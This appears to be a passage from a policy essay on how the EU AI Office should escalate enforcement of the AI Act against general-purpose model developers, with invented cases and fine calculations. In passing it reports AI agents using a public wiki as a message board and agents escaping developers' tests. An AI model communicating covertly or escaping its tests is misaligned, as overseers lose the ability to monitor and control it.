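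The AI Office instead sent its first requests mainly to companies that were not yet in informal talks with it, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). This saved staff time, since every answer has to be read. But a request now suggests that something is wrong, which it would not if every developer received one each year. With routine requests, the Commission could also fine a developer for giving a false account of its safety work in its answer. As there are only about a dozen frontier developers, sending each one short request a year seems manageable.

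Christoph also wanted the AI Office to open structured dialogues early and turn the results into binding commitments, which could bring changes without years in court. If the dialogues produced only vague assurances, developers would conclude that the AI Office avoids confrontation. But the AI Office can make commitments binding only for systemic risks, so it cannot resolve a dispute over a missing training-data summary this way.

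In the November 2026 open letter, the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for the full range of powers, up to removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the year's new models had acquired dangerous cyberattack skills and that AI systems had already attacked European computer systems. This is a good argument where harm can spread before anyone corrects it. It does not justify removing a model over a late document, which a court would probably find disproportionate.

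European industry has asked for more time and simpler rules. Chief executives called for a pause in 2025. In October 2026 a group of entrepreneurs and scientists put "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five priorities in an open letter to EU leaders, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They argued that Europe already competes with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power.

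The best reason for giving developers more time is that the Act requires state-of-the-art testing before anyone has agreed on what that is. A company can try in good faith to comply and still get it wrong, and the uncertainty burdens a small European developer proportionately more than it does Google. But this reasoning does not excuse a missing training-data summary, for which the AI Office has supplied a template since July 2025. Small companies were also not the main problem. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

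Three scholars at the University of Groningen proposed sorting the risks of general-purpose AI into three tiers instead of a single category of systemic risk. They also stressed adequate staffing and consistent enforcement, according to The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact*. Adding tiers to the AI Act would require an amendment, but the AI Office could already check the most dangerous models first.

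### Four tests

How far and how fast the AI Office should go depends on the breach. Four questions, inferred from the evidence on pollution, data protection and online platforms, help to sort breaches. The Act does not prescribe them as a way of choosing the first step, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

1. **Is the duty clear?** A fine for breaking an unclear rule teaches other companies little. The Commission also has to prove intent or negligence, which is harder if the company could not have known what to do.
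2. **How easily can the regulator see the breach?** If it can see a breach within days, it can afford to warn first, because the company gains little in the meantime. If it detects few breaches, it has to punish those it does find more heavily.
3. **How grave is the harm, and can anyone undo it?** If the harm is serious and permanent, the regulator should stop the conduct first and decide about a fine later.
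4. **Has the company cooperated?** Cooperation can justify a milder response, but it cannot count for much when the breach is itself a refusal to cooperate.

The safety duties matter most and are the hardest to check. The AI Office may never learn that a developer designed a test badly, but it will notice if the developer doesn't answer a letter or refuses to open a model for testing. It can therefore give developers time to improve their tests while being strict with any that withhold information or access.

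| Breach | Is the duty clear? | Who can see it? | Harm | If the company cooperates | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training-data summary | Yes | Anyone | Modest | Warning with a deadline | Fine |
| Weak risk assessment | Not yet | Few people outside the company | Possibly grave | Written guidance | Evaluation, then a fine or restriction |
| False answer to a request | Yes | Few people outside the company | Hides other breaches | Leniency if it corrects the answer unprompted | Fine at once |
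| Unreported serious incident | Partly | Sometimes the victims | Grave if others remain exposed | Warning for a late report | Fine at once |
| Refusal of access for evaluation | Yes | The AI Office | Unknown | Secure access on agreed terms | Fine at once |

### Missing summaries and weak risk assessments

A provider that has published no summary of its training content should get one warning before a fine. Because Article 53 requires the summary, the Commission can request it under Article 93 and set a deadline of perhaps four weeks. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it both for the original breach and for failing to comply with the request. A provider that received a formal letter in August 2026 about its missing summary has arguably already had its warning.

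Guidance suits a summary that is merely thin, because the template allows broad ranges and a company may have filled it in honestly. It also suits unclear questions, such as whether a modified version of an older model needs its own summary. If several companies make the same mistake, the AI Office can correct them all with one public clarification.

The Commission should also respond to a weak risk assessment with guidance first, but the guidance has to be in writing and name what is missing, so that both sides can rely on it. Otherwise the company can later say it did not understand what was missing, and the Commission will struggle to prove negligence.

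But if the Commission fines no one until the standard is settled, no court will help to settle it, and companies will have an interest in keeping it vague. The Commission's fine on Temu under the Digital Services Act shows that a regulator can punish a poor risk assessment before the details of the duty are clear. The AI Office could wait for a case in which the company would be at fault however those details are settled, such as one where it made no assessment, ignored a method that the AI Office had named in writing, or left out a danger that its own staff had reported.

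### Breaches that keep the regulator in the dark

The Commission should fine a company at once for a false answer, because every later decision depends on that answer. Suppose an honest answer would reveal a breach for which the company would pay €50 million, and the Commission discovers one lie in four. A company that lies pays nothing three times out of four. For lying to cost as much on average as honesty, the Commission would have to add a €150 million fine for the lie, bringing the total to €200 million, a quarter of which is €50 million.

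If the Commission halved the original fine for companies that admit a breach, a company that answered honestly would pay €25 million. A €50 million fine for lying would then be enough to deter it. The discount largely replaces a heavier penalty for lying, as long as the reduced fine still exceeds what the company gained from the breach.

Companies also make honest mistakes in long answers, and the Commission has good reason to spare a company that corrects its own error before anyone else finds it. Carelessness is harder to excuse. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to make someone clearly responsible for each answer and to check its accuracy, so a company without such checks could look negligent. Under Article 91, a company also remains fully responsible for what its lawyers submit.

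Incident reports are a harder case because the deadlines are clear but it is unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for signatories. They have 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

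A company that reports late but voluntarily has told the AI Office something it might otherwise never have learned. If the Commission fined that company heavily, others would keep quiet. A company that knows about a serious incident and says nothing until outsiders expose it does not deserve the same leniency, particularly if the victims could have protected themselves had they known sooner.

Many real cases will fall between these two. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Other coverage listed this incident among those OpenAI had not reported. OpenAI had publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, and its leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI volunteered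 the information or reported it only after the incident became public.

Refusing access is the simplest breach to prove, because the European Commission's decision sets a deadline for granting it. A provider may have legitimate worries about security or about a particular expert, but it can raise them before the deadline. For example, the Commission's implementing regulation lets it object to an expert who lacks independence. The provider cannot plausibly argue that nobody can test a frontier model safely, because ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, as Cornelißen reports.

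A single fine may not persuade a company to let the regulator examine its model. The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow each day a company refuses, when it explains how to set the amount of a penalty. But it gives no daily rate and no clear power to impose these payments. A company that has paid a fine might therefore face no further penalty until the Commission made a new request. The Commission could then restrict the model if it could justify this as necessary, and the company's refusal to let anyone examine the model would be a reasonable argument for doing so.

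### An invented case: a thin report that the company repairs

Alder, an invented company, has signed the Code and is about to release a model with systemic risk. BCLP explains that signatories must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before it goes on sale. In its report, Alder states that the model cannot mount serious cyberattacks, but it describes no tests. The deadlines below are also invented, since the Act leaves them to the Commission.

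| Month in 2027 | Step | Deadline | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | In a technical compliance dialogue, the AI Office gives Alder a written list of what the report lacks | 3 weeks | Alder sends a longer summary, but no test records |
| February | The Commission requests the records under Article 91 | 3 weeks | Alder admits that it never tested the model with its safeguards removed |
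| March | The AI Office opens a structured dialogue about restricting the model | 2 weeks to make an offer | Alder offers to switch off the model's network tools until an outside evaluator has tested it, and to run the same test on later models |
| April | The Commission makes the offer binding | Test by the end of May | A late test, or tools switched back on early |
| June | The evaluator finds a weakness, Alder fixes it and files a full report | – | The same gap in the report on Alder's next model |
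| December | The next report is complete, and the AI Office ends its extra checks | – | – |

The informal stage lasts only three weeks because the breach is hidden and the model is already on sale. The Commission opens a structured dialogue about restricting the model because it apparently cannot use Article 93 to order better testing directly. Switching off the tools is important because it stops Alder from profiting while it corrects the breach.

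If Alder had refused to make an offer, the AI Office could have consulted the board of member states and carried out its own evaluation of the model. If the February answer had been false, the Commission would have opened proceedings for a fine. If Alder broke its commitments, the Commission could open proceedings over the original failure to assess the risk.

A critic could object that Alder sold a poorly tested model for three months and paid no fine. This objection has some force, and would be decisive if the model had caused serious harm. The Commission is in effect forgoing a fine in exchange for Alder's admission of a breach that the Commission would otherwise have had to discover by testing the model. That is acceptable for a first breach that Alder repaired within months, but it would not be for a second.

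### An invented case: a company that does not answer

Birch, also an invented company, has not signed the Code, so it has to show some other adequate way of complying. In November 2026 it released a general-purpose model in the EU without a training-data summary. Its worldwide turnover is €2 billion, so the maximum fine is €60 million.

| Month in 2027 | Step | Deadline | What triggers the next step |
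|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Commission asks under Article 91 for technical documents and an account of how Birch complies | 4 weeks | No answer |
| March | It sends a second request that mentions the fine for silence, and requests publication of the summary under Article 93 | 2 weeks to answer, 4 weeks to publish | No answer and no summary |
| April | It opens proceedings and announces them | – | Birch remains silent |
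| May | It sends Birch its preliminary findings on both failures | 4 weeks, above the legal minimum of 21 days | Birch sends half the documents and publishes a summary |
| July | It fines Birch €10 million and sends a new request for the remaining documents | 3 weeks | A further failure to answer, with a higher fine |

Five months from first letter to fine would be very quick for the Commission, which took more than two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. But it would have to prove little more than that its letters arrived and went unanswered. It could save more time by mentioning the fine for not answering in its first letter, which would make the second unnecessary.

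The Commission should still fine Birch after the partial answer in May, though less than if Birch had sent nothing. If a late answer cancelled the fine, every company would learn that it could safely ignore the first two letters. Birch could have asked for an extension, but it let the deadlines pass.

A fine works less well if Birch has no offices or money in Europe. The Commission could then restrict the model, and European firms would probably stop selling products built on it. But if Birch had published the model's weights, people could keep using copies, and the Commission could do little to stop them.

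If the signatory had ignored the letters and the outsider had repaired its testing, nearly every step in the two tables should stay the same. Alder avoided a fine because it answered truthfully and fixed the problem, and signing the Code made little difference.

### Should signatories get better treatment?

Christoph favours a visible difference between signatories and other companies because it gives companies such as Meta a reason to sign. Signing also saves the AI Office work, because the office can compare a signatory's conduct with a list of measures it already knows instead of working out from scratch whether a company's own method is adequate.

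But signing is easy, and a company that hasn't signed the Code may test its models better than one that has. A regulator that is lenient with signatories may also reward large companies for promises they helped draft. The fairest compromise is to let signing affect how many questions a company receives at the start, but not how the Commission responds to a lie, a refusal or a hidden incident. A signatory that has broken the commitment at issue also has little claim to a reduced fine.

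### Should the AI Office publish its enforcement policy?

If the AI Office published a policy, companies would know in advance what leads to a warning and what leads to a fine. Escalation deters only companies that know about it, and AI developers have had just four months to learn how the AI Office escalates. If the AI Office has already announced that it spares companies that report their own mistakes, other developers will also be less likely to see it as weak when it spares one.

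But companies could exploit the policy. If it promised a warning for every first missing summary, a company could skip the summary until the warning arrived. A detailed policy would also make it harder for the AI Office to adapt while models and risks are changing quickly, and a company could cite it in court whenever the Commission departed from it.

On balance, publishing the policy looks better, provided it describes what triggers each step and does not promise that a first breach will go unpunished. For example, the wording "We normally warn once before fining a company for a missing document" leaves room for exceptions. The AI Office could keep its technical thresholds and its choice of which models to test confidential.

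### Fixed deadlines or discretion?

Fixed deadlines make it hard for a company to bargain for delay, and outsiders can see when one has passed. Discretion lets a small office drop weak cases and concentrate on dangerous ones. Member states faced this choice in 2026 when negotiating the AI Office's separate powers over AI systems. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that an early draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, while a later draft only allowed it to do so.

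A duty to open a case on every suspicion would have occupied the AI Office's specialists with trivial breaches and made the office less willing to write down its suspicions. But full discretion can leave a file untouched for years without anyone deciding to drop it, as happened to some complaints under the GDPR.

The AI Office could combine the two by setting fixed deadlines for companies and a deadline for itself to decide what to do next. Within three months of receiving a company's answer, for example, it would have to close the matter, ask for something specific or open proceedings. It could choose any of the three but would have to record why. The law already contains one small check of this kind. If proceedings began with a complaint from a firm that builds on the model, the European Commission must hear that firm before closing them without a fine.

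### What should become public, and when?

Other developers can learn only from enforcement steps they hear about, and unless the regulator publishes its steps, outsiders cannot tell patient persuasion from neglect. But a company named too early may suffer for a breach it did not commit, and developers will say less in talks they expect to be made public. Published details of a model's weaknesses can also help attackers. The implementing regulation protects confidential information and does not require the Commission to publish any step.

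The right amount of publicity probably increases with the seriousness of the step:

- During informal talks, the AI Office could publish anonymous lessons, such as "Two providers had not tested their models with safeguards removed".
- For requests for information, it could publish how many it sent, on what subjects, and how many companies answered on time.
- When it opens proceedings, it could name the company and the suspected breach.
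- When it imposes a fine, it could publish its full reasons the same day, without the confidential parts.

The last of these takes preparation, which the Commission could begin before it announces the fine. The regulation lets it set a date by which a company must identify any business secrets in a decision. If the company does not respond, the Commission may assume the decision contains none.

People who supply information need protection too, because a developer may guess who complained. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks for stronger safeguards for third parties in the parallel procedure for AI systems. The same reasoning applies to a firm that reports the developer of a model it depends on.

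Public threats, unlike public decisions, weaken each time a regulator repeats them without acting. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen. The statement reminded companies of a power they might have discounted, but any regulator can make such a threat. No study has measured how publicity affects AI developers, so these recommendations rest on what happened in other industries.

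### A small, certain first fine or a large, contested one?

A small fine for an obvious breach has several advantages. The Commission could impose it within months and would probably win in court, and other developers would know what to avoid. Among American paper mills, whether regulators issued a fine mattered far more than its size. If the Commission's first fine were large and a court annulled it five years later, the Commission would have neither the money nor a precedent.

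However, developers with billions in revenue may treat a small fine as a fee. Fining a developer for a missing document also doesn't settle how well it has to test, which is the most important question for safety. Only a contested case can settle that, and the courts will rule earlier if the Commission brings one early.

Which company the Commission fines may matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose companies think there is a 50% chance that the regulator is tough. A tough regulator would fine a small outsider for ignoring its letters 90% of the time, and a weak one would do so 60% of the time, because such a company has few allies. After that fine, companies should raise their estimate only to 60%. If a tough regulator would fine a leading developer for a clear breach 60% of the time and a weak one only 10%, a fine on that developer should raise the estimate to about 86%. These percentages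 are invented, but they explain why large companies learned so little from Ofcom's £20,000 fine on 4chan.

The best first fine would therefore punish a leading developer for a breach that is easy to prove, such as an unanswered request or a summary still missing after a warning. The fine should clearly exceed what the company saved through the breach, but it need not approach the 3% ceiling. If no leading developer commits such a breach, the AI Office should not exaggerate a trivial one to make an example of a company.

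The Commission may not get to choose which case comes first. If it starts with the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, the companies can argue that the Act does not cover testing before release. That is a reason to run a simpler case at the same time, such as one over a missing document. Such a case needs few of the safety specialists and could end in a fine before the larger case reaches preliminary findings.
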